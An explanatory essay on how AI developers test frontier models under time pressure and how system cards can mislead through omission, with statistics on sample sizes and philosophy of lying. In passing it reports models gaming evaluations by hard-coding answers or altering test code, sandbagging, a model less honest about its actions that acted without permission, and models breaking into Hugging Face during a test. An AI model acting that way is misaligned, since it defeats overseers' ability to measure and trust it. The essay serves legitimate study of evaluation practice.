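# Disclosing time-limited or reduced safety evaluations in AI system documentation

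## Safety evaluations, system cards and shrinking test time

A system card is a document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or a model report. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind write them for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Many of the claims in a card are about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether users can get past its safeguards. The tests behind those claims may have taken months or days, and the developer may have run them on the finished model or on an earlier version, but a table of scores looks much the same in each case.

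### From training to release

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns language from large and varied datasets, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a site that summarizes the company's models. Further training then shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and how it uses tools. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. An early checkpoint can differ from the released version in ability and in how readily it refuses requests. Testing often starts on a checkpoint because the final version exists only shortly before launch.

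A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether a model has a dangerous capability, behaves badly, or gives in when someone tries to bypass its safeguards. Some evaluations consist of virology questions. Others test whether the model can break into a simulated network on its own. In red teaming, the least scripted kind, people attack the model however they like and record what works.

A model that gets one attempt at a hard task, with no help, usually performs below its full ability. Evaluators therefore try better prompts, allow repeated attempts, train the model further on the task, or build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and several steps in which to work. This is called elicitation. METR, a nonprofit that also tests frontier models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that one feature they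 share is the intention to test without underestimating a model's full capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better scaffolds and techniques may later bring out more.

The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second of the Governance Framework's three risk tiers when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Nobody can test for this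 directly, so OpenAI measures proxies and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold.

A low score on these proxies can support a rule-out claim, a statement that the model lacks a dangerous capability or stays below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-out claims are also the most vulnerable to hurried testing. If a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, a low score after little elicitation may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers did too little to elicit it. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were.

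External evaluators, organisations outside the developer, do part of the testing, usually on terms the developer sets. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best known, and the British and American governments have their own testing institutes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Independent laboratories apply their own methods to an early checkpoint. Other reviewers examine OpenAI's methods and evidence without repeating the experiments, as they did for its open-weight model gpt-oss, where repeating them would have required infrastructure that few outsiders have. Subject experts work through their own scenarios with the model and score how much it helped them.

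When the work requires it, OpenAI also gives evaluators a version of the model that answers harmful requests, or lets them read the model's written reasoning. It offers to pay all evaluators and states that no payment depends on the result. But evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. The developer therefore normally sees outside findings on an unreleased model before anyone else does.

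The company decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior leadership accepts or rejects them. A committee of the board oversees the outcome. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 links the tests to the decision to release the model under level 3. External evaluators have no vote in the release decision. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objects that a company need not listen to the institutes that test its model.

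The US government has since gained some influence over model releases. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The same month OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

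Public release is no longer the only step that calls for a safety review. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues for outside testing during training because a capable model with bad aims could do harm well before customers have it.

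### Who relies on the card

Most people encounter AI through a bank, a social media platform or a news organisation that uses someone else's model, as Miriam Vogel of EqualAI pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). These organisations seldom have the means to test the model for dangerous capabilities, so they rely heavily on its system card when deciding whether to use it and what precautions to add. Regulators can compare the card with the developer's published policy, and California and the European Union legally require some of this reporting.

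Researchers and commentators use system cards to compare models and to look for problems that the developer missed. The blogger thezvi starts with the card whenever there is one. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found the card so thin that he was not confident OpenAI's tests would have caught a new dangerous capability, and relied instead on the general picture, including other users' reactions. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen went through cards and evaluators' reports to find out how long outside testers had access to each model. Most of these readers cannot rerun the tests, so they have no way to fill in details about the testing that a card leaves out.

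### GPT-4o and the single week

In July 2024 the Washington Post described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before its launch that May. The launch was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began, and testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite employees' complaints.

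A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests were done in a single week and conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that was enough time to complete them. The team had held dry runs beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to analyse the results. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

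In April the representative had agreed with company leaders that, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, but it offered no protection against a problem that a week of testing was too short to find.

The one-week figure covers only the formal evaluations of GPT-4o under the Preparedness Framework. In an account of its practice for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to various snapshots of the model for several months before deployment. The system card, as miclchen quotes it, dates their access from early March to late June 2024, which leaves about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May. Someone who knew only about the one-week evaluations, or only about the red teaming,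 would badly misjudge how much testing GPT-4o had received.

### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, and that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to eight people familiar with the matter. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report. By comparison, GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which was then close to launch, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

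Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that, according to a person familiar with the GPT-4 work, some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would have ended long before then. Later models did not necessarily need two months, since testers in 2025 had better tools and knew more about where to look.

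The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two further complaints from critics. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by training a model further on custom data to see how dangerous it could become. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints when the released model may differ from them.

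OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard required the extra training, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. The efficiency argument is fair for question sets that a computer can run and mark overnight, but weaker for elicitation and red teaming, where people need time to think of what to try next.

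Both episodes are now history. They concern OpenAI's practice in the springs of 2024 and 2025, the accusations come mostly from anonymous sources, and the company has released several generations of models since. The access times that developers and evaluators have published give a firmer, if patchy, record. These are some of the figures that miclchen collected:

| Model and release | External evaluator | Published time |
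|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

An AI model did the research for the list, and the blogger spot-checked it. The list includes only evaluations whose length was published, and testers may not have worked on a model for the whole time they had access to it. Subject to these limits, the figures do not show a steady decline. METR had three weeks with o3, the model at the centre of the Financial Times report, and three weeks with GPT-5. But none of these periods reaches the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose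 AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

Complaints from testers continued into 2026. In July, some told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits, which further reduced their testing time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

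### The pace of releases

Much of the pressure to shorten testing comes from competition. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counts the flagship models released by seven large developers: 8 from March to December 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025, and 23 in the first half of 2026 alone, or about one every eight days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in late June and GPT-6 Astra in September, roughly two months apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Fable 5 in June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

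Since early 2024, the top place on a composite index of model performance has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A developer that delays an otherwise ready model by four weeks for a 20-business-day evaluation may lose more than half of the time it could expect to hold the top place.

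OpenAI and Anthropic began to slow down, at least in part, in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and pressed ahead with tasks without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In November OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay, because they had not seen the original date. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is better evidence of a slowdown because OpenAI cancelled a release over its test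 results.

More time would help, but some models will still be released to the public after what may be called a reduced evaluation, meaning one with less time, scope, access, effort or review than the developer's own plan or policy, or accepted practice, calls for. The developer then has to decide how to label the evaluation and how close to the result to place the label. It is harder to say what makes the presentation of such a result misleading when every sentence in the system card is true. Engineers, aircraft certifiers, drug regulators and auditors were signing off on incomplete work long before system cards existed, which raises the question of what their professions require them to disclose.

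## What is lost when an evaluation is shortened or narrowed

Whether a week of testing counts as a reduced evaluation depends on what it is compared with. The most direct comparison is with the developer's own plan, but outsiders seldom see that plan, and if it allowed only a week, a week of testing would not count as a reduction. A published policy is easier to check against if it is as specific as OpenAI's commitment to run misuse tests on custom-trained models.

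Where the plan and policy give no answer, the remaining guide is accepted practice, which is still forming. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published its first guidance for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power still counts as good practice. It does endorse preregistration, in which evaluators write down their planned experiments and a draft of the report, and get both approved before they start work on the model. Anything they later drop can then be identified by checking against that record.

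### Why cuts hurt negative results most

If a model breaks into a simulated network on one attempt in fifty, a single genuine success shows that it can do so, and testers could stop there. A run of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't. With weak elicitation, a low score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and even with good elicitation, the model may succeed too rarely for testers to see it. A developer can therefore act on a dangerous capability it finds in a hasty test, but if it finds nothing, it needs the days, attempts and experts it went without before it can claim to rule the capability out.

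Evaluators need to check successes too. When METR evaluated six models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in June 2025, it found 38 attempts to cheat in 6,288 runs, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers or altering the test code. Models can also inflate their scores on multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts to reach the right answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research.

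Errors that understate a model's capabilities are harder to catch than errors that overstate them, because a tester can check a suspicious success line by line, but a deliberate failure may look the same as a genuine one. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, meaning that a model performs worse in an evaluation than it does elsewhere, and METR warned that its own set-up was not robust to this.

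### Time, scope, access and review

Less time usually means fewer attempts and fewer ideas tried. In tests with human participants, it can also change the score directly. Anthropic has several times asked PhD-level experts to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with a model's help and some without. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the protocols written with a model's help contained an average of 8.4 critical errors in the two-day trial of Claude Opus 4, 5.6 in the four-day trial of Opus 4.5 and 6.6 in the three-day trial of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 thus looked less helpful than Opus 4.5, although it did better across a suite of other biology tasks. Anthropic suggests that the different deadlines may explain part of the gap. All three averages were far above 1.8 errors, the level at which Anthropic would stop ruling out the capability, so having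 one day less did not affect the conclusion, though it might have if the average had been close to 2.

When an evaluation leaves out a risk area, readers have no result for it and have to guess from related tests. Some areas are more likely to be left out than others. NAAIMES warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever can be scored automatically. Expert red teaming and trials with human participants cost the most and take the longest, so they are obvious candidates for cutting, even though they come closest to testing how a person might use a model to do harm.

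Restricted access limits what testers can get out of a model, however long they work. METR let DeepSeek's R1 models use 8 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run and gave the other models 2 million. Its preliminary analysis suggested that only Qwen2.5-72B would gain much from a larger allowance, but an unreliable connection made that model hard to run for longer. Safeguards can also distort results. If testers get only the public version of a model, a low score may reflect its refusals, so NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on. Anthropic avoided this problem with Opus 4.6 by also testing "helpful-only" versions, which lacked the safeguards and the training against harmful answers.

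Testing an early checkpoint can add evidence when other versions are tested too, but it can miss capabilities when it is the only version tested. Anthropic found that some versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. It included all versions' scores in its assessment and reported the highest score for many dangerous capabilities, so testing the early checkpoints made the assessment more cautious. An outside group that gets only one early checkpoint may happen to receive the version that is weakest in the area it is testing.

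When there is no time to interpret the results, raw scores are published in the system card without explanation. One of Anthropic's tests asks whether a model can design DNA that evades the checks of companies that synthesise it. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, succeeded for none. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the zero was probably due mostly to the grading script, which had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. Anyone who saw only the score would have found it reassuring. NAAIMES recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs especially, because a misread instruction, a formatting error or a quiet refusal can look like a lack of ability.

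Follow-up questions also take time. In a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, five initially said that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the final count was 0 of 16. This probably made those five answers more accurate, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who had said no, so the follow-up could correct errors in only one direction. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the evaluation software under time pressure.

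Independent review comes at the end, when a fixed launch date leaves the least time for it. For Opus 4.6, a separate internal team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised both an earlier version and the final version of the capability report, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the results. Without these steps, the scores would have been the same, but only the people who ran the tests would have judged whether they had tested enough.

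### How much a small number of attempts can show

Suppose testers attack a safeguard n times and it holds every time. If each attack independently has a chance p of getting through, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make the clean record less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for n of about 30 or more because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 30 clean attempts instead of 300, the upper bound is about 10% rather than 1%.

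A short test can easily miss a rare ability. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 33% for 20 attempts and 98% for 200. Testers who stop at 20 will usually see no successes and may conclude that the model cannot do the task. A malicious user may be able to keep trying until the model succeeds, which would take 50 attempts on average.

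Some evaluations repeat each task so few times that they can miss an ability the model has. Anthropic ran each autonomy evaluation 30 times on Opus 4.6 and in most cases reported the best result. An ability that shows up in 2% of attempts has a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 30 runs. METR ran each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models eight times on each of 131 tasks. Those 1,048 runs per model were plenty to estimate the overall average METR wanted, but eight failures on one particular task are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.

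These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but in AI testing they are often similar. Three hundred attacks may consist of 30 prompts with ten repeats each. If the repeats of a prompt always turn out alike, the 300 attempts contain no more information than 30, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. Usually the repeats agree only in part. A rough correction from survey statistics is to divide the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is around 5.5%. The prompts themselves may also be alike because one person wrote them all in an afternoon, and attackers will use different ones after release.

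Cost is one reason for small samples. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or just under $2 each, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). But running a frontier model once through the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829. Ten passes would strain a small outside evaluator's budget, but a company that trains frontier models can easily afford them, so cost is a weaker reason for developers to use small samples.

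### Weak elicitation

More attempts do not make up for weak elicitation. Repeating a task shows testers only how the model performs with the prompts and tools they gave it, but a rule-out claim has to hold for the best set-up a determined user could build. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the task requires, the model will fail every attempt, whether testers run 30 or 3,000. After 3,000 failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate, but that bound applies only to the model without the tool.

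In one test in the Opus 4.6 card, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation for an AI system. Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speed-up, which it equates with 40 hours of work by a human expert. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one. The standard result must have been below 214, so whether the model crossed the threshold depended on the scaffold. Anthropic took the result as a sign that current tools were holding the model back. It based its rule-out mainly on the staff survey, not on this test or its other automated tests, most of which had become too easy for the model.

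A doubling is unusual, and Anthropic itself calls the score exceptional. Its other results in the same card show how much the effect of a different set-up varies:

| Test | Model | Change in set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Shared scaffold to OpenAI's own | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Opus 4.6 | Low to maximum reasoning effort | 55.1% | 65.4% |
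| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | Opus 4.6 | One agent to several | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Opus 4.6 | Longer instructions | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| MCP-Atlas (using tools) | Opus 4.6 | High to maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 59.5% |

The effects of better prompts and scaffolds range from a slight loss to a doubling, so adding a standard margin cannot correct a poorly elicited score. Evaluators have to try them and measure the result.

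METR spent roughly one workday eliciting the abilities of each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warned that other scaffolds might bring out much more. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest of the six, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 31 minutes, with a confidence interval from 13 to 64 minutes. That interval covers only results with the scaffold METR used and does not account for what a second day of elicitation would have added. METR concluded that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models of late 2024. If METR put more effort into eliciting the abilities of those earlier models, DeepSeek may have been less far behind than it appeared.

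Careful elicitation also uses up test questions. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score will overestimate the model's performance. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. That leaves only 20 to 30 questions for the score in a 100-question test, so an evaluator with a small test has to choose between better elicitation and a larger sample.

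### When testing less is reasonable

A developer that has already tested a stronger model thoroughly may learn little by repeating all the same tests on a weaker one. For Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, skipping expert red teaming and trials with human participants. This was less testing than it had done for Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic explained that it had fully tested Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, and judged it to be below the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. If Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in this field, it must also be below the threshold. An EU exemption for similarly safe models is based on the same reasoning.

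The argument depends on how well Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, because anything the company failed to elicit there is also missing from the case for Opus 4.8. It also depends on a fair comparison between the two models. Mythos Preview scored higher on most of the biological risk tests and on seven of nine general life-science tests, with one tie. But Opus 4.8 scored higher on two of the risk tests, including the DNA test with the faulty grading. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the company does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Still, if the zero for Mythos Preview was an error, the test cannot show that Mythos Preview is the stronger model.

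In the other test, the models predicted how well RNA sequences would function. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set slightly more accurately, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.77. Anthropic objected that a real designer would develop only the most promising sequences, so it added a measure restricted to the top 5%, on which Opus 4.8 did far worse (−0.03 against 0.21). The objection is sensible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had chosen the measure beforehand.

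On balance, the comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion for biology. The evidence is weaker for chemistry, where Anthropic inferred the risk from the biological tests, one organic chemistry test and red teamers' findings on Mythos Preview. A comparison of capabilities also leaves out any risk added by wider access, which Anthropic had to consider separately because Opus 4.8 was available to the general public and Mythos Preview was not.

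A test also loses much of its value when no result would change the decision. Anthropic applies its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons to every new model at the public frontier, whether or not it can show that the model needs them. It therefore focused on improving its tests for novel weapons and left the tests for known ones largely unchanged.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises advice from France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. INESIA recommends that they first establish which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then start with light tests to find out whether anything needs a closer look, and state the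 limitations clearly in their reports. Light tests are good at showing where to investigate further, but they can miss rare or hard-to-elicit abilities, so evaluators should set a low threshold for deeper testing.

Beyond this, there is little agreement on what to cut first. UK AISI had listed this as an open question from the network's discussions with industry, and the July 2026 guidance still does not specify which steps an evaluator with few resources should keep.

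*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing how much an evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes. If the burden is clearly disproportionate, a cheaper and less effective evaluation may be the better choice. The burden depends partly on the developer's resources and release strategy, and partly on how far the developer created the constraint itself. A small outside laboratory with a week's access to a model has a good case for a narrower test. OpenAI set GPT-4o's launch date itself, so by this standard the date was a poor reason to compress the evaluations.

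## When an accurate report still misleads

Even a developer with good reasons for testing less has to describe what it did. Suppose a developer planned two weeks of tests on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but stopped after three days to meet a launch date, having seen nothing alarming. If it writes in its system card that it completed the planned tests, the statement is false. If it writes only that "our biosecurity tests found no dangerous capability", the sentence is accurate but a half-truth, because most readers would be less reassured if they knew the tests had ended eleven days early. The company could also stay silent by leaving biology out of the card. Or it could print the reassuring sentence on page 1 and mention on page 90 that it stopped early. Nothing is then missing from the document, but anyone who stops reading before page 90 will believe the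 same thing as a reader of the half-truth.

Silence is the hardest of these to judge, because every document leaves most things out. It can still deceive people who have reason to expect a mention. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, retells an example from Kant, who imagines putting his luggage outside his front door to make his neighbours think he is leaving town, without saying a word. A card without a biology chapter is less deceptive than the luggage, since an experienced reader will notice the gap and nobody can quote a missing chapter as evidence of safety. But a newcomer who doesn't know that such cards usually cover biology may assume there was nothing to report.

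### What readers infer beyond the words

The standard account of how people communicate more than they say comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison literally means only that the friend hasn't been there, but the speaker has "implicated", in Grice's term, something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal.

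Listeners can work this out because they assume the speaker is cooperating. Grice divided this assumption into four groups of maxims. Listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), to avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for (Quality), to be relevant (Relation), and to be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Grice compares Quantity to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two.

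The half-truth about biosecurity satisfies the maxim of Quality, since it is true and the company has evidence for it. But it breaks the maxim of Quantity by leaving out that testing stopped after three days. Readers assume the company would have mentioned this, so they conclude that the tests were completed. Disclosing the early stop only on page 90 would supply the information but break the maxim of Manner.

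Grice also distinguishes a speaker who quietly violates a maxim, and so may mislead, from one who openly opts out by saying something like "my lips are sealed". This distinction matters for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because a developer may have good reasons not to publish which pathogens its tests covered or how it ran them. Confidentiality seldom justifies hiding the fact that details were withheld. If the developer says it is withholding them for security, readers can allow for the gap.

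Grice's best-known example is a professor's reference letter for a philosophy student. It says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Anyone who knows what such letters normally contain will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy. In Barber's version, the student is brilliant, and the professor deliberately drives her out of academia with a letter that contains nothing false.

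Grice's rules for conversation arguably apply to a system card, because a developer publishes it so that other people can rely on it. If readers had to assume that everything unmentioned had gone badly, the card would be of little use to anyone, including the developer. But Grice himself thought that letter writing fitted poorly with the idea that speakers are bound by something like a contract. He hoped to show instead that anyone who wants to give or receive information has an interest in following the maxims, though he wasn't sure he could. Later theorists have modified or replaced his principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wary readers will also discount what a developer writes because they know it has a product to sell.

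### Is misleading better than lying?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that misleading someone is no better than lying to them when everything else is equal, though many people feel it is less bad. She concludes that, outside a few special contexts, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. As Barber reconstructs her argument, the distinction could matter only because of a difference in outcome, motive or method, but the outcome and motive are the same, and choosing a carefully worded true sentence over a false one is a trivial difference in method. In one of Barber's examples, a man has sabotaged another man's parachute, and the victim asks whether he packed it properly. The killer seems no less a murderer if, instead of lying and saying yes, he rolls his eyes and replies that no, he just stuffed it in and tied a knot in it, which is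 true but sounds like a joke.

Webber (2013) replies in *Liar!* that society should condemn lying more strongly than misleading, because once a lie is discovered, the liar's statements and hints both become worthless. People who catch someone misleading them stop trusting what that person hints at, but they can still believe what the person states outright, and can get at the truth by asking a direct question. The journalist Jeremy Paxman once asked the former Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard never gave a straight answer, and viewers could see what he was avoiding.

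Webber's argument is weaker when the misleading statement is in a document. A journalist or regulator may be able to ask the developer a direct question, but a small company choosing a model usually can't. Expert readers still have an advantage, because if they trust a developer never to print a falsehood, they can study its wording for what it avoided stating.

Other philosophers think misleading is usually worse than lying. *Better Lie!*, whose abstract appears on the Diversity Reading List, argues that a liar needs the audience only to accept what he asserts, while a misleader also needs them to work out a further meaning in good faith. The misleader therefore exploits more trust. This describes the biosecurity half-truth fairly well, since readers fill in the missing eleven days themselves because they assume good faith.

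Barber takes a position between Saul's and Seana Shiffrin's. Shiffrin holds that lying is a distinctive wrong because moral life depends on reliable communication, and therefore on words precise enough to hold speakers to. Barber agrees that communication needs protecting but sees no reason to protect only explicit statements. He proposes a wider category, dishonesty, which means stating or insinuating something one knows to be untrue. Scattering a neighbour's rubbish on his lawn to make him think there are foxes around is deceptive but not dishonest in this sense, because it expresses nothing, whereas telling him "I never realised we have foxes" is dishonest.

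Someone who misleads can often deny having meant anything false. Barber responds by comparing two shoplifters. One disables the security tag, while the other drops goods carelessly into his bag and claims an innocent mistake whenever a guard stops him. The second thief is harder to convict, but he has stolen just as much. A developer makes the same kind of excuse when it defends its card by pointing out that it never called the tests complete.

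Stokke argues in *Lying and Misleading in Discourse* that whether a statement is a lie or merely misleading depends on which question the speaker is answering. In his example, Doris insulted her boss, Sean, at a party, but they stayed friends, and she later lost her job in general cutbacks. If someone asks why Doris lost her job and William replies that she insulted Sean at a party, Stokke counts the reply as a lie. If the question is how Doris gets on with Sean, the same reply is only misleading, because William could still add that they are friends. Van Elswyk raises two objections to this account in *Deceiving without answering*, but it is useful for thinking about documents, where headings often serve as the questions. The sentence "our biosecurity tests found no dangerous capability" reports a result under the heading "Tests we ran", but readers will take it as a plain no under "Can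 the model help build a biological weapon?" A developer could bring a true report close to a false claim just by moving it under a different heading.

Outside philosophy, people seem to see little difference between lying and misleading with true statements. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported on psychological research into this practice, called "paltering". More than half of the business executives in a Harvard course admitted doing it in some or most of their negotiations, yet people distrusted it as much as lying. This suggests that a developer gains little from careful wording once readers find out, though it does not settle the moral question.

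None of these positions treats misleading people as harmless. They disagree about how bad it is compared with lying. A standard for system cards does not have to settle that question, but it does need a way to tell whether a presentation misleads.

### The reasonable-reader test

Under the test proposed here, a presentation misleads if a reasonable reader would draw a stronger conclusion from it than the work supports, and disclosing the omitted fact would have changed that conclusion.

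Presentation includes headings, charts, order and placement as well as words. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, showed an audience of statisticians a graph of COVID-19 rates in Georgia counties. Each number may have matched its date and county, but the arrangement suggested a steady decline that had not happened.

The reasonable reader reads the summary and the chapter that concerns them, understands roughly what the evaluations are for, and does not know what the developer had planned. A good example is an employee deciding whether a bank should use the model. A professional evaluator would be a poor standard, because evaluators ask how long the testers had and what they skipped, so half-truths would rarely count as misleading. Someone who only glances at the charts would also be a poor standard, because almost anything could mislead them.

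Under the second part of the test, developers can omit details that would not change a reader's mind. If the evaluations were fully automatic and finished in three days as planned, for example, developers need not report the number of days. Reporting too much can also mislead. Grice noted that listeners look for a reason why the speaker included surplus information, and a card with two hundred caveats makes it hard to find the three that matter.

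The word "reasonable" makes this test vague, a difficulty courts also face when they rule on half-truths, and honest people will disagree about borderline cases. But a developer can try the test before publication. It can show the draft summary to a few colleagues who were not involved in the evaluations, ask what they conclude about the model, then tell them the omitted fact and ask again. If several change their minds, the fact belongs in the summary. Colleagues may be more charitable than outsiders, so this check will miss some problems.

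#### Intent

A statement can mislead even if its author didn't mean it to. Saul describes negligent misleading with the example of Fred, a public health official who knows about a shortage of COVID-19 tests. He truthfully announces that confirmed rates are falling, without considering how people who don't know about the shortage will take this. He means no harm, but his listeners come away with a false belief. A rival test counts a statement as misleading only if its author meant it to mislead. This fits the way people assign blame, and Saul includes intent in her definition of a deliberately misleading statement, but the test would exclude Fred's announcement.

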